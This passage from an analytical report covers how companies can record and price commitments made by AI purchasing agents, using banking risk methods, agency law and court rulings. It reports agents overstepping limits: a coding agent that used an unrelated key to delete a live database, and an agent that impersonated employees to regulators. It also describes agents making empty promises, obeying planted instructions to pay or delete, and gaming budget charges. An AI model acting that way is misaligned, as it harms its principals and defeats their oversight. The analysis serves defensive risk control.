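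| B: retainer | Yes | Put the price of each approved job in escrow | Ordering work that nobody has approved |
| C: guarantee | Yes, up to $50,000 | Hold $50,000 or find an insurer | Giving guarantees that nothing covers |
| D: order for 10,000 units | Yes, but with no maximum | Hold $25,600, which is too little one time in twenty | Ordering without a price cap |
| E: access to customer files | No | Pay for legal claims and repairs | Giving outsiders access to these files |

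The guarantee is the best candidate for insurance, because a claim may never be made and the amount is capped. But an insurer would worry that the company might take less care over its work once insured. A performance bond would not solve the company's problem, since the company would have to repay the bank for any claim the bank paid.

For the order, the company can remove only the agent's ability to sign contracts without a price cap. The agent can still buy the units, and a reserve can always cover the capped cost.

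The company should remove the agent's ability to give a supplier access to the customer files, rather than rely on reserves or insurance. The agent could prepare the request and a person could grant it, perhaps for a copy of the files without names or addresses. If the agent grants access itself, the company can close the supplier's account once somebody notices, but it can't delete copies the supplier has already made.

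## Whether a system can recognise a commitment when an agent makes one

A bank usually knows when it has made a commitment, because it signed the credit line or booked the trade. The hard part is estimating the amount. Credit Suisse misjudged how much it could lose on Archegos, but it knew about the trades. The purchasing agent, however, can create a claim on its company in one sentence of an email. Suppose it gave guarantee C by writing to the customer, "If our work falls short, we'll cover your losses up to $50,000." The charge should be $50,000 under full counting and $25,000 at bank percentages, but it is zero under every method if nobody enters the email in the ledger.

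### When an agent's words bind the company

Agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. *Actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent it may do. *Apparent authority* covers what the principal has led outsiders to believe the agent may do. A shop assistant whose manager has privately banned discounts has no actual authority to give one, but a customer who reasonably believes the assistant has that authority may be able to hold the shop to the discount.

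*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to a customer-service chatbot that made up a discount code. A customer paid a deposit on a large order and quoted the code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The article argues that the chatbot's actual authority does not matter if the business led customers to think the chatbot could offer discounts.

Software can't be an agent in the strict legal sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard US definition, which requires one person to agree that another person will act for them and under their control, and that other person to consent. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of that definition, calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". She still thinks apparent authority could help courts assign liability when a company presents such a tool to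 outsiders. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, doubts that courts need the doctrine, because the user of a tool is liable for it anyway. Mik adds that apparent authority assumes the customer sees two parties, whereas someone using Amazon's shopping bot probably thinks they are dealing with Amazon.

The company can end up paying under either route, so the dispute matters little for a ledger. But the ledger has to include commitments the agent had no permission to make, because a private instruction may not protect the company from a customer who never saw it. Those commitments are also the least likely to go through the proper channel.

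US legislation on contracts made by software predates language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The 1999 act lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with someone else's program, but a company whose own program made the mistake generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

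Attribution is the difficult condition when an agent does something nobody expected. Hoppe (2026) argues in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that under US law, every action of an AI agent has to be traced to a person or company, even if neither the user nor the developer intended it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person.

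### A refund in Canada and a promise in China

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within a week, and did not get the reduced fare.

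Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The C$650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at the reduced fare.

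The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline had carelessly given wrong information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A description of a refund policy can therefore cost a company as much as a promise to pay the refund, and software that searches messages for promises could miss it. The liability also depends on what the customer does next, which no one can tell from the message.

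A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When Liang objected, it offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that AI can't form a legal intention of its own, and that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger. It found no evidence that the provider had used the chatbot to convey a willingness to pay. It also held that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the offer because such systems are so unpredictable. According to Sixth Tone, the court also noted that the developer hadn't authorised the chatbot to express the company's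 intentions.

The purchasing agent's company would probably have trouble using this defence. It deployed the agent to tell suppliers what the company wants to buy, which is the link that the court found missing in Liang's case. The two decisions also differ on reliance, because the Canadian tribunal expected a customer to trust the chatbot as much as any other page of the website, while the Chinese court expected users to know that chatbots make things up. So a supplier that knows it is dealing with an AI agent might have a weaker claim in Hangzhou than in British Columbia.

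In the United States, McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) advises that a chatbot is more likely to bind a company that presents it as an official channel. In English law, a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller brought them sufficiently to the buyer's attention beforehand (Cripps, 2026), but an AI agent may accept terms without showing the user anything. A company whose agent bought a subscription this way might therefore argue that the no-cancellation clause doesn't apply. Until a court or the provider agrees, to be cautious, a ledger of the agent's obligations should still include all the remaining payments.

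### What deployed agents have promised

In Anthropic's Project Vend, the onion contract never took effect, so it created no exposure. It would have been easy to detect, since the draft terms used the word "contract" and gave a quantity and a price. The approval process was weaker. Seymour Cash, the AI manager, was supposed to approve every financial decision. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes the manager's shortcomings partly to the fact that both agents ran on the same underlying model. Claudius was also easily confused about who held authority. It accepted a staff member's unsupported account of a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

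Anthropic's partner in the project, Andon Labs, has since given agents real businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The rent is about $7,500 a month (Good Morning America reports), or roughly $270,000 over three years, so people made the largest commitment. But Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Neither a payment limit nor an email filter would detect a job offer that an agent makes by phone.

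In *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna reports arranging consignment deals within the shop's first 13 days. In a consignment deal, a shop sells goods that still belong to someone else. The shop pays nothing when it makes the deal, but it owes the owner money after each sale and may have to return unsold stock.

An agent's memory is a poor substitute for a ledger of its commitments. The agent Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually had to ask Luna to search its memory for its own rules.

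Andon Labs also signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. It told Mona to run the café profitably and work out the details itself, and Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. The electricity contract runs for three years (Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*). Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent interviewed and hired a barista without human involvement. Andon Labs's instructions were so broad that it could hardly argue Mona had no actual authority to buy electricity. Kolt raises the same difficulty with the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million without specifying which methods it may use.

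Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Software that identified the agent's messages by the name at the bottom would have attributed these emails to the employees.

These cases show that agents can make unrecorded promises through many channels, including web forms, phone calls, office chat and emails sent in someone else's name. They aren't evidence of how often ordinary business agents do this, because they come from one company that sets up experiments to find failures.

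### Detecting promises that an agent can't keep

Tang and colleagues have tested software that detects an agent's promises, though they were looking for ones that the agent had no means of keeping. They distinguish three reasons why such a promise is empty:

- *Capability:* the agent has no tool for the job, as when it offers to email a summary and can't send email.
- *Timing:* the agent promises a reminder for tomorrow, but nothing will make it run tomorrow.
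- *Delegation:* the agent promises that a colleague will call, but it can't contact any colleagues.

They gave four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." The models answered each request with five sets of tools, in two roles, and with and without a short description of what they could do after the conversation. This produced 23,440 replies. A reply failed if it contained an empty promise, claimed to have done something that the agent hadn't done, or promised something feasible without making the necessary tool call. For a general assistant with no description of its limits, the failure rates were:

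| Tools | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same basic tools, plus long-term memory | 28.8% |
| The same basic tools, plus tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools. It also judged all the models, including itself, so this comparison is less reliable.

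Telling the small models about the limits reduced their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Explicitly instructing them to call the right tool or decline reduced failures more, but also led them to refuse more requests that they could have met. Checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite it if it failed was the most effective fix. This lowered the failure rate without tools by 42.5 percentage points and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

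The most useful part of the study for an exposure ledger is the detector, a language model that picks out promises about the future. Tang and colleagues compared it with 400 human labels. People agreed with 94% of its flags, but it found only 69% of the replies that contained such a promise. If it missed guarantees at the same rate, a company whose agent emailed twenty guarantees of $50,000 each would have about six missing from its ledger, worth roughly $300,000. Half of the labelled replies were drawn from those the detector had already flagged, so it could be less accurate on ordinary messages.

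The detector's accuracy on binding commitments is unknown, because the study left out much of what a company would need to find. It excluded text that an agent writes on the user's behalf, such as a drafted email, so it would have excluded the guarantee to the customer. It also counted offers separately from promises, although a supplier can turn a firm offer into a contract by accepting it. When tested on an outside collection of labelled conversations, the detector found only 20% of the statements labelled as commitments. Tang and colleagues explain that the collection includes accepting and declining offers, which they had deliberately left out, but many contracts begin when someone accepts an offer.

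An agent's ability to keep a promise is also a poor guide to what the promise could cost. "A colleague will call you back" may be empty and cost nothing. A check for empty promises would miss the $50,000 guarantee, because it is feasible.

### Obligations that leave no message

A scheduled job, a running sub-agent or an access key may not appear in any message, but it usually leaves a record on a system that the company controls. The ledger software can query the scheduler for waiting jobs, the computing platform for running programs and the identity system for keys that still work. None of this requires interpreting language. Setting an end time also caps the obligation. A computing job that costs $50 an hour and stops after 24 hours can be charged at $1,200 when it starts.

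The records can only be as complete as the company's knowledge of its own systems. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in a test environment. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent found a key to PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage holding the live database. That key would not have appeared in a ledger of the permissions PocketOS meant to give the agent. It might have appeared in a ledger of every working key, but the company would still have needed to know that the agent could read the file.

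Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have AI agents in use that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge. A ledger connected only to approved agents can't count the commitments that unapproved agents make.

### Three ways to fill the ledger

A company could set up a contract tool as the only way for an agent to make commitments on its behalf. The agent would fill in a form with the other party's name, the maximum cost, the end date and the cancellation terms, and the software would reserve the budget before signing. This comes closest to a bank's position, because the same step produces both the ledger entry and the contract. Desai and Riedl argue that this general kind of software architecture, in which a server decides which requests to carry out, can restrain an agent more firmly than the law restrains a person.

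A contract tool doesn't stop an agent from making promises elsewhere. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the small models failed to call their scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed to do so for 1.2%. An agent could similarly write "we have a deal" in an email and never fill in the contract tool's form. To prevent this, the company would have to replace the agent's free-form email with fixed messages, such as a request for a quote.

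It could also state in every message that only orders signed through its system are binding. This should make it harder for a supplier to claim that it reasonably believed otherwise. The notice needs to be in the message itself, since Air Canada's link to the correct policy didn't help the airline. The notice would also be less effective if the company regularly honoured deals its agent had made by email. The main drawback is lost business with suppliers who negotiate by phone or email, unless a person deals with them.

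A second option is to let the agent write freely and have a classifier read each message before it goes out. This suits negotiations, but the classifier would miss commitments made outside those messages, such as when the agent clicks "I accept" on a website or makes an offer by phone. It also needs the whole conversation, because a reply of "Yes, go ahead" could approve a font or a $40,000 retainer. Even when it correctly flags a commitment, someone or something still has to work out how much the commitment counts against the agent's limit. The classifier also requires an extra model call for every message and delays each one it holds.

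The company could also charge anything that the software doesn't recognise at the highest rate. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do this when an action fits several categories, and it works well for tool calls because a company can list its tools. It is much harder with free text. Suppose an agent sends 200 messages a day and the software clears 190 of them with high confidence. If the other ten were charged at $50,000 each, an agent with a $100,000 budget would have to stop after the second. At $5,000 each, the ten would use only half the budget, but a real $50,000 guarantee among them would be charged at a tenth of its maximum. A person could probably read those ten messages and correct the charges in less than an hour a day.

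| Method | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Contract tool as the only route | Promises made outside the tool | Suppliers who won't use it, and less freedom to negotiate |
| Classifier on outgoing messages | Clicks, calls and promises in unusual wording | A check on every message, and some false alarms |
| Highest charge for anything unrecognised | Commitments wrongly cleared as harmless, and anything the software never sees | Blocked work, or a person's time to review it |

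The methods work better together. The contract tool can handle ordinary purchases, the classifier can check for promises made outside the tool, and the high default charge can apply when the classifier's result is uncertain. The default also gives developers a reason to route commitments through the tool, where the charge is lower.

To learn how many commitments it has missed, the company can compare the ledger with what other people ask it to pay. An invoice, claim or renewal notice with no matching entry points to a commitment that the software failed to record, and the company can trace it back to the message or click that created it. The company would find some of these sooner if it asked suppliers for regular statements of what they think they are owed. It would find an unrecorded subscription within a month this way, but it might not find the emailed guarantee until the customer claimed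 $50,000.

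## Whether exposure can be priced when losses move together and agents adapt

A ledger that lists every commitment can still understate what the company may owe if its charges are too low. A charge of $4,000 for a $40,000 retainer is enough only if most contractors bill little and the few who bill in full do so at different times. If one event leads all of them to bill in full in the same month, the company owes ten times what the ledger counted. Counting every retainer in full doesn't depend on how contractors bill, so estimated charges are the better method only if they are adequate in bad months as well as ordinary ones.

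### The run on credit lines in March 2020

As the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, companies drew on their credit lines in case they lost their income. Li, Strahan and Zhang (2020), in *Banks as Lenders of First Resort*, calculate that business loans at US banks grew by $482 billion between 11 March and 1 April. Their evidence suggests that the banks had already promised all of this credit. The loans grew by more than 6% a week in those three weeks, compared with an average of 0.12% a week over the previous 45 years. This was the fastest weekly growth since records began in 1973. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, weekly growth reached only about 1.2%.

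Models built on earlier years missed much of this. According to Li and colleagues, a simulation using pre-pandemic data put the drawings at $264 billion, a little more than half of the actual increase in lending. Acharya, Engle and colleagues explain in *How credit line drawdowns and repayments affected bank performance during COVID-19* that companies had previously drawn on their credit lines for separate reasons, but in March 2020 they drew together. They also estimated how much companies would draw if share prices fell by 40%. The estimate is about 26% using data from the 2007–2009 crisis and about 40% using data from the pandemic, so a bank that had prepared for a repeat of the earlier crisis would have been about a third short.

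But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, companies did not rush to draw on their lines, according to *A Case for AXI* (2025), although the unused amounts were very large then too. A bank therefore can't apply one "stress percentage" to every kind of crisis.

Regulators' percentages also proved too low in places. In a survey for the Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms*, more than half of the supervisors named credit-line drawings as the most common and material drain on banks' cash. About a third of those saw customers draw more than the liquidity rules assume. Another of these rules requires banks to set aside cash for collateral on derivatives, based on the largest 30-day flow in the previous two years. After two calm years, that amount was too low. It then rose by 43% on average between December 2019 and June 2020, and could stay high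 for two years after the shock. A company that calculates its agents' charges from recent records should expect the same pattern, with the lowest charges just before a shock.

Credit conversion factors are usually estimated from borrowers who defaulted in the past, and this method has a related weakness. Most of those borrowers failed at different times, so the average describes a typical failure and is a poor guide to a month in which thousands of healthy companies draw on their credit lines at once.

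The banks survived partly because many companies deposited the money they had borrowed. Deposits grew by about $1 trillion in the same weeks, twice as much as lending. The US central bank also supplied a huge amount of cash. The purchasing agent's company has neither protection. A contractor who sends it a large bill doesn't deposit the payment with it. Acharya and colleagues found that banks whose capital suffered more from the drawings cut back more on other lending. For a company, commitments that fall due together would likewise use up money its other agents were counting on.

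### Wrong-way risk

Struggling borrowers draw the most on their credit lines, so a lender's exposure tends to be largest when a loss is most likely. This is called *wrong-way risk*. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) distinguishes general wrong-way risk, which comes from market conditions that make many counterparties more likely to default, from specific wrong-way risk, which comes from the nature of the deal. For example, a bank might buy the right to sell a company's shares back to that company at a fixed price. If the shares collapse, the company owes the bank a large sum and probably can't pay it.

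An agent's principal has to worry about its own ability to pay. Suppose the principal is a company whose customers discover a serious defect in its product. Customers claim on their guarantees, the company needs its contractors for repairs, and new sales stop, so the bills are highest in the months when the least money is coming in.

Wrong-way risk also spoils the common shortcut of multiplying averages. Suppose that in nine sessions out of ten an agent has a 1% chance of causing harm, which would cost $1,000. In the tenth an attacker is at work, the chance is 11%, and the harm would cost $11,000. The average chance is 2% and the average cost is $2,000, which multiply to $40 per session. But the true average loss is

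0.9 × 1% × $1,000 + 0.1 × 11% × $11,000 = $9 + $121 = $130.

Nagaraj and Lee find the same effect in a simulation of a customer-service agent. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions, and each one simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, makes the damage harder to repair and widens the agent's reach. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average is $1,775, 2.1 times as much. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs are illustrative, so the factor of 2.1 is not an estimate for any real company, but multiplying averages understates the loss whenever these factors rise together.

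### Why the choice of risk measure matters

An exposure ledger adds up charges, so it needs a kind of charge that is safe to add. The high quantile that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use, which banks call value-at-risk, isn't. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, show this with two bonds that each repay 100 if all goes well. Each has a 3% chance of repaying only 70 and a 2% chance of repaying 90, and the two never fail together. On average each repays 98.9. The losses below that average, in the worst 5% of cases, are:

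| | Bond A | Bond B | A and B added up | Both bonds as one holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| Expected shortfall | 20.9 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 27.8 |

Value-at-risk is the *smallest* loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one bond, that is the loss when it repays 90, because the chance of repaying 70 is only 3%. For the two together, the chance that one of them repays 70 is 6%, so value-at-risk is now the larger loss. Adding the separate figures gives 17.8, but the pair's value-at-risk is 27.8. Expected shortfall averages all the losses in the worst 5%, so it includes the larger loss even for one bond.

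The sum of separate expected shortfalls is never less than the expected shortfall of the total, however the losses depend on each other. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), this is why the Basel Committee replaced 99% value-at-risk with 97.5% expected shortfall in its market risk rules.

The difference is clearer for guarantees. Suppose the company gives ten guarantees of $50,000 each, and each has a 2% chance of a claim. The claims might have unrelated causes, or all ten might depend on whether one design is defective.

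| | Ten unrelated causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one claim | 18% | 2% |
| Ten separate 95% quantiles, added up | $0 | $0 |
| 95% quantile of the total | $50,000 | $0 |
| Ten separate expected shortfalls, added up | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected shortfall of the total | $67,000 | $200,000 |

The company looks safer by the quantile when the losses share a cause, although one defect would then cost it $500,000. The summed expected shortfalls cover both columns, so the charge can be set without knowing which one is true. They are still an average over bad cases rather than a maximum, so if the design is defective, the company owes two and a half times the $200,000 it was charged.

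Expected shortfall also can't correct a wrong estimate of the chance or size of a single loss.

### What happens when the charges are wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several kinds of wrong charge on their simulated purchasing agents. With correct charges, losses never went over the company's tolerance in 300 runs. With errors, they did so often:

| Error | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
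| Every charge is half the correct amount | 32% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared shock cuts the share of money recovered from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same shock, with higher charges after a short delay | 39% |

Halving the charges did less damage than one might expect because the correct charges kept average losses well below the tolerance. With a full budget, losses had averaged 0.48 times the tolerance. Half charges allow twice as many purchases, which brings the average to about 0.96 times the tolerance, so ordinary variation takes a third of the runs over it. A company whose charges left less room to begin with would have fared worse.

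The mislabelled transfers show how much the charge depends on the category. An amount may be wrong by a factor of two, but labelling a final payment as refundable can reduce its charge to almost nothing.

The shared shock is the closest to March 2020. The charge of 52 cents per dollar was right for ordinary days, when the company lost 25 cents on average, but during the shock it lost 75 cents. This problem was not visible in the ledger, because every charge was recorded correctly and the total stayed within budget. Expected shortfall, calculated from the same ordinary days, gives a charge of about 60 cents, which is still too low.

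### Whether agents really act together

Simulated agents act together because someone programmed them to, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of agent tests to see whether real agents do too. In one collection, researchers had planted instructions in material that agents would read while working on different tasks. On average, a planted instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, such as a payment or a deletion, and the lowest figure was 48%. Individual agents took such actions only occasionally, so a monitor watching one agent at a time would have had little to notice.

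In the other collection, agents that repeated the same task tended to take the same actions. This is weaker evidence, because every agent should give a refund to a customer who is owed one. Neither collection records losses in money, and the planted instructions came from tests designed to mislead agents. Still, the results show that agents can behave in related ways even when their tasks are unrelated.

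A shared model is one likely reason that losses move together. Nagaraj and Lee compare the reserve per agent that would cover reversible losses 99% of the time. A single agent needs $2,245. For 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, because good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another. If the 256 agents share a model, it falls only to $782 each, because whatever deceives one tends to deceive the rest. Sharing a model therefore raises the reserve for the whole fleet from about $39,000 to about $200,000.

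They conclude that such a fleet earns essentially no credit for diversification. Their own figures are slightly more favourable, since $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs. But the benefit levels off, and adding more agents on the same model doesn't bring the figure down towards that of an independent fleet. The gap depends on how strongly the failures move together, which they assumed rather than measured.

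Tests of one agent also don't reveal the danger. When Nagaraj and Lee made attacks on different agents more likely to coincide, none of their single-session limits failed. Only the fleet's total changes, so a company has to test that total.

### Too few losses to learn from

Banks at least have long records, while an agent's principal may have only a few dozen finished contracts, most of them signed by a model it has since replaced.

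The worst cases are the hardest to estimate. *Risk measures and Margining control* (2016) points out that a year of daily prices contains about 250 observations, so an estimate of expected shortfall for the worst 1% of days uses only three and can change a lot with the next sample. A company with 60 finished contracts would have to estimate its worst 5% from three contracts.

Even a long record without claims may prove little. If 100 guarantees all covered the same design, the record is closer to one observation than to 100. Similarly, 100 contracts from one calm year provide little evidence of how contracts behave in a turbulent one.

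Waiting for better data helps only to a limited extent. American banks had 47 years of weekly lending figures in March 2020, and nothing in those figures resembled that month.

### When the agent can learn the tariff

A borrower usually neither knows nor cares which conversion factor its bank applies. The factors matter more to an agent under an exposure budget, because it can finish more of its work by choosing commitments that count less against the budget. It can learn which commitments those are from which requests the software accepts, without seeing the factors themselves.

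Suppose contractors have billed an average of 10% of the cap on the company's past retainers, because the company used retainers for occasional advice. The agent now needs $40,000 of programming. A fixed-price contract would use $40,000 of its budget and a retainer capped at $40,000 would use only $4,000, so it chooses the retainer. The contractor does all the work and bills the full amount. After ten such jobs, the ledger has counted $40,000 and the company owes $400,000. The agent deceived nobody, and the 10% average was accurate until the agent relied on it to choose retainers for work that would reach the cap.

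Banks adapted to exposure rules by writing 364-day credit lines when short lines had a lower conversion factor. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* notes that value-at-risk can give a large firm an incentive to split into two smaller ones, because their separate requirements may add up to less than the large firm's. Acerbi and colleagues point out that, in the example with two bonds, a program set to minimise value-at-risk would put all its money into one of them. An agent trained under a budget based on 95% quantiles could likewise learn that guarantees with a small chance of a claim use none of its budget, and give them freely.

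A deliberate attacker is a harder case than an agent that merely prefers low charges. Banks normally rank scenarios by likelihood, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that for attacks a company should ask how much effort each one would take, because an attacker will choose whatever does the most harm for the least effort. How often attacks have happened in the past doesn't limit which one an attacker chooses.

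### What a company can do about it

The simplest protection is to set charges too high. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring in this direction because somebody would quickly notice excessive charges, while charges that are too low cause no complaints until losses occur. When charges were four times the correct amount, the simulated agents carried out only 5% of their proposed purchases by value.

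High charges use up the budget room that estimating exposure was meant to free. If the charges on the purchasing agent's retainer and guarantee are doubled to $8,000 and $50,000, the total for all four contracts rises to $115,100 and no longer fits a $100,000 budget. The guarantee now counts in full, while the retainer still counts at only a fifth of its cap.

A company could instead raise the charge for each further commitment that depends on the same event. The first guarantee on a new design might cost the agent $20,000 of budget and every later one the full $50,000. Ten would then use $470,000, close to the $500,000 that a defect would cost. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, developers can declare groups of related commitments in advance, or the software can detect a burst of similar requests and raise its charges. Detection has to be very fast. In a burst of 50 steps, a delay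 of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than having no detector. Detection suits long contracts even less, because the agent may have signed them months before the event, and raising the charge afterward doesn't cancel them. Declaring the groups at signing avoids the delay, but someone has to know that the commitments are connected, which may not be obvious when two suppliers with different names buy from the same factory.

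Stress scenarios don't require probabilities. The company picks an event, works out what it would owe if that event happened, and limits that amount. At Credit Suisse, a limit of this kind gave a much steadier warning about Archegos than the quantile did. Acharya and colleagues want supervisors to include credit-line drawings in bank stress tests, and calculate that this would have added more than $366 billion to the capital shortfall of US banks at the end of 2019.

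Nagaraj and Lee found that making every condition moderately worse at once broke all of their limits, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3, whereas changing a single condition often broke only one or two. A company that tests only one dramatic failure at a time could miss these breaches. It could also err by basing its scenarios on the last crisis, or by softening a test that its agents keep failing, as Credit Suisse did.

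Keeping prices out of the agent's reach, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design does, prevents false labels as long as the company can trust both the software that connects the tools and the people who classify them. It does not help with the ten retainers, because the agent there never changed the tariff and only chose the contract with the lowest charge. To catch that, the company has to monitor which contracts its agents sign. If retainers grow from a tenth of new work to more than half, the old billing record no longer describes them, and the charge should return to the full amount until there is a new record.

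### The four contracts in a shortage

One event could affect three of the purchasing agent's contracts, even though they look unrelated. Suppose the units in contract D become scarce and their price rises from $2 to $3. The company can't get enough units elsewhere, so its work for the customer falls short and the customer claims on the guarantee. The contractor spends weeks on a workaround and bills the whole retainer.

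| | Estimated charge | Owed in the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| A: subscription | $31,500 | $31,500 |
| B: retainer | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| C: guarantee | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| D: order for 10,000 units | $25,600 | $30,000 |
| Total | $86,100 | $151,500 |

The company owes $65,400 more than the ledger counted and $51,500 more than its $100,000 budget. Its own estimates totaled $97,100, which would have left it $54,400 short. Most of the gap comes from the retainer and the guarantee. The unit price, the only part with a proper statistical model, adds just $4,400.

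How likely this is depends almost entirely on the connection between the contracts. Suppose the contractor has a 10% chance of billing in full, the customer has a 2% chance of claiming, and the price has a 0.3% chance of reaching $3. If the three are unrelated, the chance of all of them together is

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.003 = 0.000006,

or six in a million. If the price rises that far only in a shortage, and a shortage always brings the other two, the chance is 0.3%, which is 500 times higher. The chance for each contract on its own is the same in both cases, and so is every charge in the ledger.

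Full counting with a $3 price cap also gives $151,500, so for these four contracts a limit on the shortage scenario would allow no more than full counting does. It allows more once the company takes on an obligation that a shortage would not affect. Suppose the company can afford to owe $155,000, and the agent wants to give another $50,000 guarantee, F, on a job that needs neither the units nor the contractor. Full counting would bring the total to $201,500 and rule F out. Stress limits would allow F, because the company would owe $151,500 in a shortage and, with D at its usual charge, $107,100 if only the new job went wrong. The extra room exists only if the two guaranteed jobs can't fail together. If the same engineers do both jobs, or the same AI model checks both, one mistake could lead to claims on both guarantees, and the company would have to count both in full.
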